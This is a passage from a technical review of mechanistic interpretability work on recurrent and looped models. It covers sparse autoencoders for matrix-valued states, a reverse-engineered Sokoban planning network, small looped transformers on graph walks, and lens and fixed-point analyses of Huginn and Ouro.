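More recent work looks at the recurrent state itself. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on models whose state is a matrix. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 language models, each token updates the state as follows:

$$S_t = g_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $g_t$ is a forget gate, $\beta_t$ is the strength of the write, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are vectors computed from the token. Later tokens read the state with a query vector. A standard sparse autoencoder learns directions for vectors, but here each token adds a rank-one matrix to the state. Young therefore made every dictionary entry a rank-one matrix too, so that an entry can replace a write.

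The equation also shows how long an intervention lasts. Add a small matrix $\delta$ to the state, keep the text fixed, and subtract the original run from the changed one. The new writes cancel, which leaves

$$\delta_t = g_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\delta_{t-1}$$

This is exact within the layer because the layer's gates and keys come from lower layers, which the change doesn't reach. If every forget gate is 0.95, about 8% of the change remains after 50 tokens, or less if later keys overlap with it. For this kind of layer, the equation resolves part of the question raised in the review about tracing effects across state updates.

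Young tested the dictionary by replacing single writes in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. At 92% of 4,851 positions, using the dictionary entry kept the final predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. In Mamba-2, with entries shaped to fit its own updates, the figure was 88%. However, beating deletion is a fairly weak test, and results were at chance in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and in RWKV-7. The special form also mattered less than one might expect, since an ordinary autoencoder whose entries were reduced to rank one afterwards did equally well on the small Qwen model, though it was 6.6 points worse on Mamba-2. Fewer than 1% of individual entries reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary with a different random seed.

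The parts that a tool picks out may matter without being the only ones that do. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the units in Mamba whose step size $\Delta$ is unusually large at the start of a text. In the original Mamba, where every channel has its own step size, disabling these channels in the smallest model raised the loss on the first few tokens by 3.8 nats more than disabling random channels. In Mamba-2, groups of channels called heads share a step size. Disabling the heads that the probe selected also did great damage, but disabling a second set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, did at least as much.

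Jiang and Zhang also tested Mamba-2 by changing only the step sizes that the probe had read. This moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. So the probe found heads that affect the loss, but the step sizes it read account for little of that effect. The contrast between the two Mamba versions suggests that sharing a gate across many channels makes such mismatches more likely, though the versions differ in other ways too.

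Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used a similar idea to improve performance. They looked for a layer that seemed to restrict the flow of information, selected the directions in it that varied most with the step size, and multiplied them by two or five. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the procedure selected 668 of 768 directions, which is close to rescaling the whole layer. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the method found a specific bottleneck.

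Researchers have also applied circuit methods to these models. Jiang and Zhang cite Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, who adapted a well-known transformer circuit analysis to Mamba, and Sharma and colleagues, who located factual associations in Mamba's middle layers.

### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed explanation of a trained recurrent network in this literature is for a much smaller model that plays Sokoban. In this game, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the network, which learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in planner.

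The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which apply the same small filters, or kernels, at every square of the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It then carries its state over to the next move, so it is recurrent in both depth and time. When unrolled, it has nine layers for one move and 450 for a game of 50 moves.

Bush and colleagues had already trained probes that could read the agent's planned moves from its state and change them. They suggested, based on how these plans developed, that the agent searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the planned moves can be read without a probe. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square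 means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there.

To test this, they erased a channel's stored value before each move and let the network recompute it from the current picture alone. The channel could still take part in the computation but could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. In the unrolled network, this amounts to cutting one connection between successive moves. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10%. Path channels outnumber the others, but that explains only part of the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41%.

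Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86% of cases for the channels that describe box movements and in 99.7% for the channels that pass the next move to the output. It worked in only 53% of cases for the channels that describe the agent's own path, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing along the directions found by probes worked in 83% of cases for boxes and 21% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

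Because the plan is visible in single channels, one can read the algorithm from the kernels that connect them. In simplified form, and leaving out the LSTM gates, the update for the "right" channel $p$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$p_{i,j} \leftarrow \phi\big(a\,p_{i,j-1} + b\,p_{i,j+1} + \text{turns}_{i,j} - c\,\text{rivals}_{i,j} + e_{i,j}\big)$$

where $\phi$ keeps the values bounded. The term with $a$ extends a path forwards from a box, and the term with $b$ extends one backwards from a target. The "turns" term lets a path continue from another direction, with a smaller weight, so the network prefers straight lines. "Rivals" are the other directions planned for the same square. The last term, $e$, comes from the picture. It starts paths next to boxes and targets and is negative at walls.

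The same kernels also let the network abandon a bad plan. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and weakens it, so an alternative can take over. In one test level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In another level with two equally good routes, they removed the kernels through which the directions suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active, whereas the intact network soon settled on one.

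This explanation is a rule that applies at every tick and square, not a list of kernels for each copy of each layer in the unrolled network. The rule also yields predictions beyond the steps used to find it. A path grows by a few squares per tick, so the shorter of two paths usually connects first and the agent takes it. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer path.

They also used the rule on larger boards. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares and failed on a 16 by 16 zigzag level. After they multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.2, it solved that level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. Weight sharing helps here because editing a shared weight changes every tick at once.

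The LSTM carries most of its plan from move to move in the layer's output state. When the output state was replaced with its average value at the start of each move, the network solved no puzzles. Doing the same to the memory cell lowered performance by 21%.

Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation isn't complete. They couldn't interpret 21 channels, and many individual kernels are shifted or extended versions of the idealised pattern. But they found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

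### How small a fully understood network is

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, sets a stricter standard that even tiny networks rarely meet. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest of these models that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

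LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a narrated edition of ARC's post, lists three case studies of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One model has 32 parameters, which suggests that it has four state units and reads three numbers. The model that ARC tried but failed to fully understand has 432 parameters, which is consistent with 16 state units and ten numbers.

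The larger network has only 160 state units when unrolled for its ten inputs. Hosseini and colleagues' verifier handled 640 over the same number of steps, so proving that a network has a certain property can be much easier than explaining how it works. *AlgZoo* presents understanding such models as a step that should come before fully understanding language models, and describes the field as not close to full understanding even at this size.

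## Controlled experiments on small looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same weights at every step, but the state changes between steps, so each step may do something different. To test this, researchers train small looped transformers on tasks where every intermediate result is known. They can then measure how much progress each step makes and compare models that differ only in their training.

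### Progress on a graph walk

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained models to walk through a graph of ten nodes. Each node has one outgoing and one incoming edge, and the prompt lists all the edges. The query gives a start node and a number of hops from 1 to 8, and the model has to name the node where the walk ends. For example, on the cycle 0 → 1 → … → 9 → 0, eight hops from node 3 lead to node 1.

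The models repeat a two-layer block eight or six times and were trained only on the answer after the last step. On 512 unseen cycles with all ten start nodes, Wu and his co-authors applied each model's output head after every step and recorded the most frequent prediction.

In five of the twelve eight-step models, the prediction moved one node further at each step. In two others, it moved two nodes at a time, reached the answer at step 5 and stayed there. The rest were less regular, and one model advanced only one node in total over its first five steps and then seven in a single step. The five six-step models can't finish an eight-hop walk at one hop per step. Three of them moved two nodes at a time and then stopped, and another began with moves of two nodes and finished with moves of one.

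These counts measure only what the output head can decode, pooled over many examples. A step that leaves the prediction unchanged may still compute something useful. The block computes the same function at every step, but the state can carry information that changes what the block does next, like the stored bending point in Hutter and colleagues' squaring network.

### Steering a frozen block

To test whether the state has this effect, Wu and colleagues froze the block $F$ and trained a small map $J$ to change the state just before it:

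$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t)), \qquad J(h) = h(D + AB) + b$$

Here $D$ is diagonal, $AB$ has rank 48 and $b$ is a bias. The map acts on each token separately, so only the frozen block can look up an edge elsewhere in the prompt.

In one experiment, a six-step model finished an eight-hop query and then ran one more step. Without a map, the extra step produced the next node in 48.2% of cases. With a map trained for that target, it did so in 99.6%. A second map, trained to move two nodes ahead, succeeded in 98.2%. The block's weights were the same in all three conditions.

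The maps worked less well in sequence. Two one-hop maps in a row, each followed by the block, reached the right node in 93.6% of cases, and two two-hop maps did so in 68.1%. A two-hop map followed by a one-hop map scored 74.5%, while the reverse order scored 65.3%. After eight maps, accuracy was about 10%, roughly chance for ten nodes. Training a map for repeated use helped only within the range it was trained on. In a separate set of eight-node models, such maps were 97.4% accurate at steps 9 to 16 and 35.1% at steps 17 to 32.

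Other six-step models responded differently to the same sequences. The three that had advanced two nodes at a time without any map reached the right node in 85 to 98% of cases with two two-hop maps, but in only 18 to 23% with two one-hop maps. This suggests that a map works best when it matches what the block already does.

A controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues supports this. They trained five pairs of eight-step models. The two models in each pair had the same initial weights and training data, but one was scored only on the final answer, while the other was also scored on the correct node after each earlier step. They then fitted maps for one extra step, with three possible targets.

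| Training | Map | Stays at the answer, % | Moves one hop, % | Moves two hops, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | none | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | none | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Final answer only | one per target | 100 | 66.5 | 50.5 |
| Every step | one per target | 100 | 100 | 13.2 |

Scoring every step made one-hop moves easy to select and two-hop moves hard. Wu and colleagues conclude that the maps select computations the block has learned and don't add new ones. The evidence supports this conclusion, but a failed map doesn't prove that the block lacks the computation, since a different kind of map, or the same kind fitted differently, might select it.

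### Patching attention patterns and outputs

An attention head computes a pattern $\alpha$, which sets how strongly it reads from each token, and a value $V$ for each token. Its output is $\alpha V$. Patching in the pattern from another run changes where the head reads, while patching in the output also brings in the values from that run.

Suppose run 1 is at node C and its graph has the edge C → D. Run 2 is at node A, and its graph has the edges A → B and C → E. Without a patch, run 2 answers B. If run 2 receives the head's attention pattern from run 1, the head should read the entry for C in run 2's own graph, and run 2 should answer E. If it receives the head's output from run 1 instead, it should answer D.

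Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on three small six-step models and on Ouro-2.6B. For Ouro, they wrote the graph as sentences about ten people passing a letter and asked who would hold it after a given number of passes. They fine-tuned Ouro on one to four passes and froze it, then trained a map on one to eight passes and applied the map before steps 2, 3 and 4. They patched one head in each small model and sixteen heads at Ouro's fourth step.

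| Patch | Predicted answer | Small models, % | Ouro, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | E | 77.8 | 71.1 |
| Output | D | 80.9 | 93.8 |

Patterns also account for much of the maps' effect. In the small models, copying patterns from a run with the one-hop map into a run without it raised one-hop accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. The reverse patch lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. Exchanging patterns between runs with different maps often switched the answer. Two-hop answers in the one-hop run rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, and one-hop answers in the two-hop run rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. Wu and colleagues chose the three models because they showed both one-hop and two-hop progress, so the models are not a random sample.

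The effect was stronger in Ouro. On 256 questions about eight passes, the model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying only the sixteen heads' attention patterns into the run without the map gave 248 correct answers. Copying their values instead gave no correct answers, as did inserting patterns from step 2 at step 4.

### What a weight matrix does at each step

A fixed weight matrix can play different roles in an algorithm depending on its input. In the small models, the same attention weights helped find either the next node or the one after it, depending on the state. Studying the weights alone can show which operations the block could perform, but not which one it performs at a given step.

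A head in an ordinary transformer may do different things for different prompts, but in a looped model the same head can also play several roles within one forward pass. A circuit found at one virtual layer therefore may not work the same way in the other copies of that layer, and needs to be tested at each step.

### How training sets the progress per step

Progress was much more regular in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained looped transformers on sequences of permutations. At each position, the model had to output the result of applying all the permutations so far. Running parity is the simplest problem of this kind, with only two possible results. The models solved the positions from left to right at a nearly constant speed, which matched the number of steps allowed in training. The table shows the results for permutations of four objects.

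| Steps allowed for $n$ items | Speed needed to finish | Measured positions per step |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

Retraining a model with a different number of steps changed its speed. Models that solved one position per step sped up to 2.4 positions per step when retrained with fewer steps, and models that solved 2.4 slowed to 1.2 when retrained with more. Patching confirmed that these positions mark real progress. Replacing the state at one position disrupted only later positions that the model hadn't yet solved.

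The rule has exceptions. Parity models never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per step, however many steps they had. On a harder set of 60 permutations, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5. In Wu and colleagues' graph walks, eight steps for eight hops require a speed of only 1, yet some models moved at 2. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues scored every position in the sequence, whereas Wu and colleagues scored only the final answer and did not constrain how the model reached it.

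In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the number of steps in walks around a cycle of 16 nodes. They trained linear probes to predict each node on the walk from the state after every layer. With 16 steps for eight hops, two of the three models they probed advanced about one hop per step. Models with only four steps made several hops within a step, but their blocks were also larger, with eight layers instead of two, so each step could do more. These models also receive a learned signal for the step number, which gives the block a direct way to behave differently at each step.

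### Tied and untied networks on the same task

Sesodia and colleagues also compared a four-layer block run eight times with an untied network of 32 separate layers. The two networks have the same depth, but the untied one started from its own random weights and could learn a different solution. At the learning rate used in most experiments, all five looped models solved the task and none of the five untied ones did. At a lower rate, the looped models again succeeded in all five runs and the untied ones in four. At a still lower rate, each type succeeded once.

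Looping therefore made training less sensitive to the learning rate, but the untied network could also represent a solution. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of weight sharing, because only the looped models had the step signal and a special initialisation.

The successful looped and untied networks organised the work differently. On a four-hop question, the probes detected successive nodes a few layers apart in the looped model. In the untied model, they detected no nodes beyond the starting one in the first 25 layers, then all the rest between layers 26 and 30. Scoring the untied network's intermediate layers during training made its progress more gradual. An explanation of how the looped network solves the task therefore wouldn't fit the untied one.

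For each number of steps tested, the logit lens followed every hop in only one of the trained models, although probes could decode the hops in most of them. Failing to find intermediate answers with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't compute them.

### When an answer is ready to use

An answer can also be readable from a state that the model is still using. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped transformers to simulate Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a few internal states, and for each input symbol it emits an output and moves to a new state. The prompt contains the machine's rules and up to 32 input symbols, and the main models run for one step per symbol.

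In these models, the answer at position $k$ first became correct at step $k$. To test whether later computation used that answer, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols. At step 8, they copied the hidden vector at position 8 from one run into the other. In each of ten models, for all 237 suitable pairs, the altered run then gave the correct answers for the input the vector came from at all 24 remaining positions. This is strong evidence that the models process one symbol per step and pass the result to the next position.

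However, models scored only on the final position fell from full accuracy at step 32, where training had stopped, to 22% at step 64. Scoring one randomly chosen position per example instead kept accuracy at 99.8%.

Even in the models that kept their answers, final accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1% when Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state as soon as its answer became readable. Freezing it two steps later restored accuracy to 99.8%. Later positions needed updates that earlier positions received after the earlier positions' answers became readable. A lens or probe can therefore find the first virtual layer where a position's answer is readable, but the position may still need the layers after it.

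### Splitting training-data influence by step

The experiments so far examine what happens when a model runs. Kaissis and colleagues asked which steps training examples influence. They start from TracIn, introduced earlier. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, g_k(z) \cdot g_k(z')$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to the shared weights. As shown earlier, this gradient is the sum of the gradients for the copies in the unrolled network. If $\phi_{k,t}(z')$ is the test example's gradient for copy $t$, the influence at that step is

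$$\mathcal{I}_t(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, g_k(z) \cdot \phi_{k,t}(z')$$

Adding these terms over all steps gives the original TracIn score. In the scalar example, where the copies' gradients are 0, 0.5 and 0.3, the self-influence of 0.64 splits into 0, 0.40 and 0.24.

Storing every copy's full gradient would take too much memory, so Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradients during the backward pass with a random projection that preserves dot products on average. In a looped model with 135 million parameters, the relative error was about 3.9% for the influence at each step and 2.2% for the total. The step influences computed from compressed gradients still added up to the total computed the same way, apart from rounding.

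The decomposition is thus exact, but computing it in practice requires approximation. It also has TracIn's limits. A TracIn score measures how well gradients align along the training run, which doesn't prove that removing an example would change the model's behaviour. The score is easiest to interpret for plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with optimisers that rescale the gradients.

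#### A cycle of four states in a parity model

Kaissis and colleagues first used the method on a one-layer looped transformer that had learned parity and was 100% accurate on 40-bit strings, about twice the longest training length. On the string 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four steps. They then found four clusters in the hidden states, which the model visited in a repeating cycle. A lookup table from cluster to parity was correct on all held-out alternating strings and on about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test strings.

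The running parity of 0101… is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0…, which repeats every four bits, so the rhythm alone can't show whether the model has an internal four-step cycle or is just following the string. The result on ordinary strings is better evidence that the four states matter in general. Wu and colleagues also used a four-step period to track accuracy in their parity models, but they caution that this doesn't establish an oscillator in the hidden state.

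#### Sudoku and a small language model

On Sudoku, the influence of training puzzles lasted into later steps for harder test puzzles, which also gained more from additional steps. Hard training puzzles had more influence overall than easy ones, but the timing of that influence barely differed. On the easier test puzzles, 24.9% of the influence of hard training puzzles fell in the second half of the 32 steps, compared with 24.0% for easy training puzzles.

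Kaissis and colleagues also tested a looped chat model with 328 million parameters on school mathematics problems. Influence grew almost exponentially towards the last step, which usually accounted for at least half of it, however many steps the model ran. They suggest that the model keeps an implicit count of its steps.

A simpler explanation is that the gradient shrinks as it passes back to the early copies. If it halves at every step and the steps are otherwise alike, the last step accounts for about half the total whether the model runs for 4 steps or 16, even if the model has no step counter. To tell the two explanations apart, one could look for a step count in the hidden states and change it to see whether the model behaves as if it were at a different step.

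### From small models to language models

Small models allow strong tests because researchers know the right answer after every hop, can train matched pairs with different objectives, and can repeat a run from many random seeds. These experiments provide several clear counterexamples, any one of which is enough to show that loops with the same weights don't have to make equal progress.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about what a language model does by default. Sesodia and colleagues' largest models have about 26 million parameters, and their tasks have one correct intermediate result at each hop, which ordinary text rarely has. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of steps, whereas each of their models was trained with a fixed number and could adapt to it.

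Wu and colleagues' experiments on Ouro narrow this gap by showing that state and attention patterns can redirect a 2.6-billion-parameter model, though training still had a large effect. In a second task, Ouro repeatedly removed the leftmost adjacent pair of antonyms from a list of words and had to name the pair removed at a given turn. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on only the requested answer and another on the pair removed at each step, both for up to four removals. After they fitted a map to each copy, the first correctly answered 98.0% of questions about removals five to eight, and the second 7.8%. Because both tasks involved fine-tuning, the results show what Ouro can learn to do with its steps but don't show how it uses them on ordinary text.

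## What feedforward readouts show in released looped language models

Several groups have examined released looped models without fine-tuning them. They decode states with the model's own output layers, compare attention patterns and measure how far the state moves. None of these methods fits a map from one step to another.

### Two lenses on Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, unrolled Huginn for 16 steps and decoded the state $s$ after each of its 68 virtual layers in two ways. One was the logit lens, which uses the output matrix $W_U$. The other, the coda lens, first passes the state through the two coda layers $C$, which the model itself uses only after its last step:

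$$z_{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{norm}(s)\,W_U, \qquad z_{\text{coda}} = \mathrm{norm}(C(\mathrm{norm}(s)))\,W_U$$

The test questions were short arithmetic problems such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". The researchers told the model to give only the answer, so it had to do any intermediate work in its hidden states. On 100 questions, they tracked the rank of the token the model finally predicted. In ordinary transformers, the logit lens usually shows a rough early guess that improves smoothly with depth. In Huginn, the rank jumped up and down with every pass through the four-layer block.

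The two lenses also differed in which layers they made readable. With the logit lens, the final token ranked high after most layers of the block but low after the fourth, whereas with the coda lens it ranked high only after the fourth. In one example, the logit lens decoded a fourth-layer state as words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

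Huginn's training explains part of this. The coda receives only the output of the block's fourth layer, so it was never trained to decode the outputs of the other three. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output is unusual because it must work as input to both the coda and the first layer of the next step. It is still unexplained why the first three layers' outputs are readable with the logit lens, since nobody trained them to be.

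### The search for a hidden chain of thought

Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results. If Huginn solves $2 \times 3 + 1$ in stages, 6 should become prominent before 7. They selected 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single-token numbers. They read each lens at the layer where it worked best.

The final answer and the intermediate result both rose quickly in rank in the first few steps, with the final answer generally ahead. Around step 6, the intermediate result moved ahead in most examples, and the researchers did not explain why. They concluded there was little evidence of a readable chain of thought.

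The comparison token in this test was "the", a weak baseline because a model that expects a number may favour every digit over "the", including digits that play no part in the calculation. Comparing with an unrelated digit would have shown whether the rise of the intermediate result was specific to the calculation. The negative result is also limited, because Sesodia and colleagues found small looped models whose intermediate answers could be read with probes but not with the logit lens. Lu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out hidden reasoning, and they suggest activation patching as a next step.

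They also found that running more steps did not replace written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of the problems with four steps, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning and 64 steps, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring.

### Fixed points for every layer

Blayney and colleagues asked whether the states of looped models settle. They begin with a short proposition. Suppose that a block applies layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$ in order and has a fixed point $h^*$:

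$$B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(h^*))\cdots) = h^*$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides and writing $h_1^* = B_1(h^*)$ gives

$$B_1(B_k(\cdots B_2(h_1^*)\cdots)) = h_1^*$$

The state after the first layer therefore also returns to itself after one full round, and repeating the argument proves the same for every layer. The layers' fixed points can differ. For instance, let $B_1(h) = 0.5h + 1$ and $B_2(h) = h - 0.5$. The block's fixed point is 1, and the state goes from 1 to 1.5 and back to 1 at every step. Comparing neighbouring virtual layers would show the state changing at every layer, even though each physical layer's output stays the same from step to step.

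Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 steps on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state at step 128. Huginn, Parcae-770M and a retrofitted Llama approached that state quickly, while Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. The Huginn states that did not settle either circled or kept moving in one direction, as Huginn's developers had already observed. This happened for about 0.02% of tokens on the maths problems and 0.14% when the prompt began with a long description of a persona. The percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye, but such tokens were rare under all the settings they tried.

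If the state settles, attention must settle too. Let $X_t$ be the input to one layer's attention at step $t$ and $P_t$ the resulting attention pattern. With $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ for the layer's query and key matrices and $d$ for the width of a head, the attention scores are $X_t M X_t^\top / \sqrt d$. Their change between steps is

$$\frac{(X_t - X_{t-1})\,M X_t^\top + X_{t-1} M\,(X_t - X_{t-1})^\top}{\sqrt d}$$

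The softmax at most halves a change in its input. If the norm of $X_t$ never exceeds $b$, then

$$\|P_t - P_{t-1}\| \le \frac{b\,\|M\|}{\sqrt d}\,\|X_t - X_{t-1}\|$$

This argument requires tied weights, because $M$ must be the same at both steps. In all four models, a layer's attention pattern over eight steps was most similar to the same layer's pattern at other steps. This was true even for Ouro, whose state had not settled, so similar attention patterns don't prove that a model has reached a fixed point.

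Olszowiec and colleagues used a different test on eight models, counting a token as settled if the state's last movements were less than a quarter as large as its first ones. By this test, 10 to 19% of tokens settled in Ouro-1.4B, compared with 93 to 96% in Ouro-2.6B. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, reports that the two models have the same width and design but different numbers of layers.

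The result for Ouro-2.6B doesn't show that the model has a fixed point. If the state's movements had sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the last would be a fifth of the first, so the token would count as settled. But if the movements continued this pattern in one direction, the state would travel without limit. Similarly, Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's movements became small although the model never reached a fixed point.

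### The role of input injection

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues ran randomly initialised 12-layer models with several kinds of normalisation. None of the models settled without input injection, and most settled with it, but those with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers remained unstable.

A simplified update helps to explain this. Leaving out the nonlinear part of the block,

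$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e$$

where $e$ is the encoded prompt. The state settles only if the spectral radius of $A$, which is the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In a block without injection that adds its result to the old state, $A$ is the identity matrix and the radius is exactly 1. With injection, $A$ is part of a learned matrix. For a state of width $D$ and random entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, the radius is about $\sigma\sqrt D$ when $D$ is large. Under a common way of setting the starting weights this comes to about 0.82, so the model begins on the stable side. The trained retrofitted models had radii between 0.45 and 0.52. The analysis doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, because they normalise the running state.

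Injection alone does not guarantee stability. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which $A$ was a single number $\rho$, and every version received the prompt at every step. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model stayed stable for 128 steps, although it was trained with at most 16. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. In the simplified update, setting $\rho = 1$ adds the same amount to the state at every step, so the state grows forever. Injection lets the model use a small $\rho$, because old state can fade without the model losing the prompt.

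Cosine similarity between states, a common feedforward measurement, can approach 1 even when the states are not converging. This happened in one configuration of the random models without injection, where the state grew so large that each new contribution barely changed its direction. Distances between states would have shown the growth.

### Stages that repeat at every step

Ordinary language models tend to work in stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues tested whether looped models spread these stages over all their virtual layers or repeat them at each step.

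Their main measure is a mixing score. For a text of $n$ tokens, it averages the entropy $H$ of each token's attention weights and divides by the largest entropy possible at that position:

$$\text{mixing} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{H(P_{i,:})}{\log i}$$

A token that attends to only one token scores 0, and a token that attends equally to all available tokens scores 1. Plotting the score layer by layer gives a profile for each step. The researchers correlated this profile, including any prelude and coda, with a feedforward model's profile.

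| Looped model | Feedforward model for comparison | Correlation | Settles at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | yes |
| Parcae-770M | same design, trained with one step | 0.81 | yes |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 | no |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 | yes |

The retrofitted Llama was built from the model it is compared with, so it probably inherited much of that model's profile. Its prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, and only the middle stages repeat. Ouro is the more interesting case because its developers trained it from scratch and its whole stack repeats. Its correlation is only moderate, though it reaches 0.64 at the first step. The developers made Ouro-2.6B by duplicating the layers of the smaller Ouro model, so it goes through the stages twice per step. Each half of its block resembles a complete Llama.

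Blayney and colleagues trained small models for four steps with a loss on the final output only, and these models also developed stages that repeated at each step. Repetition like Ouro's can therefore arise without deep supervision, which requires every step to end in a prediction.

Huginn settles without showing these stages, so settling doesn't imply that a model has them. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's normalisation of the running state in every layer. Other work links the stages to massive activations, a few entries of the state that become extremely large, and the normalisation prevents such growth. When Blayney and colleagues disabled the part of the retrofitted Llama that produces its massive activations, its stages no longer resembled those of the feedforward model. This supports their explanation, but training a Huginn without the extra normalisation would test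 it directly.

Multiple-choice probes were generally most accurate in the middle of a step, while the logit lens became more accurate towards the end, as in feedforward models. The probes on Huginn improved for about ten steps and then levelled off.

### Why the end of a step is easier to decode

In Ouro's later steps, the logit lens was fairly accurate at the start of each step, less accurate in the middle, and recovered by the end. Ouro has no coda, so the last layers of the block must produce a state that the output matrix can decode. The first layers of the next step have to turn that state back into a form usable for computation.

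Deep supervision creates this pattern because it trains the states at the end of Ouro's four steps, but not those in the middle of the block, to work with the output matrix. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens agrees with the model's final choice of token 60 to 92% of the time at the ends of steps.

Huginn's training has a similar effect through the coda. The number of steps varied at random during training, so the coda had to decode the block's output after many different numbers of steps. The logit lens skips the coda and loses this advantage, which is why it fails where the coda lens works.

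Olszowiec and colleagues argue that reading a looped model after any step needs no approximation, because each step ends at the same place in the network. This is right for Ouro's four trained steps but less clear for Huginn's first step, because Huginn was trained with 32 steps on average and rarely with only one. A poor prediction after that first step may mean that the model hasn't computed the answer, or that the coda can't yet decode it.

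### When the prediction is decided

Olszowiec and colleagues read each step's prediction through the model's own output path. They consider a token decided at the first step after which the top prediction no longer changes. Their eight models include two Ouro Thinking models, which are versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning. They call models with input injection re-read loops and those without it carry loops.

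The table gives the ranges across datasets for settled and decided tokens. The last three columns give the average next-token accuracy on the prompt after the first, best and last steps.

| Model (steps run) | Loop | Settled, % | Answer tokens decided at step 1, % | First | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (6) | carry | 10–19 | 70–85 | 0.534 | 0.605 | 0.580 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (6) | carry | 40–62 | 61–83 | 0.484 | 0.505 | 0.463 |
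| Ouro-2.6B (6) | carry | 93–96 | 83–92 | 0.561 | 0.604 | 0.602 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (6) | carry | 86–92 | 73–90 | 0.476 | 0.486 | 0.452 |
| LoopUS (20) | carry | 100 | 29–36 | 0.240 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| Parcae-1.3B (8) | re-read | 100 | 85–90 | 0.368 | 0.404 | 0.402 |
| Huginn (16) | re-read | 98–99 | 28–42 | 0.454 | 0.622 | 0.620 |
| Rec-OLMo (16) | re-read | 100 | 83–93 | 0.437 | 0.455 | 0.453 |

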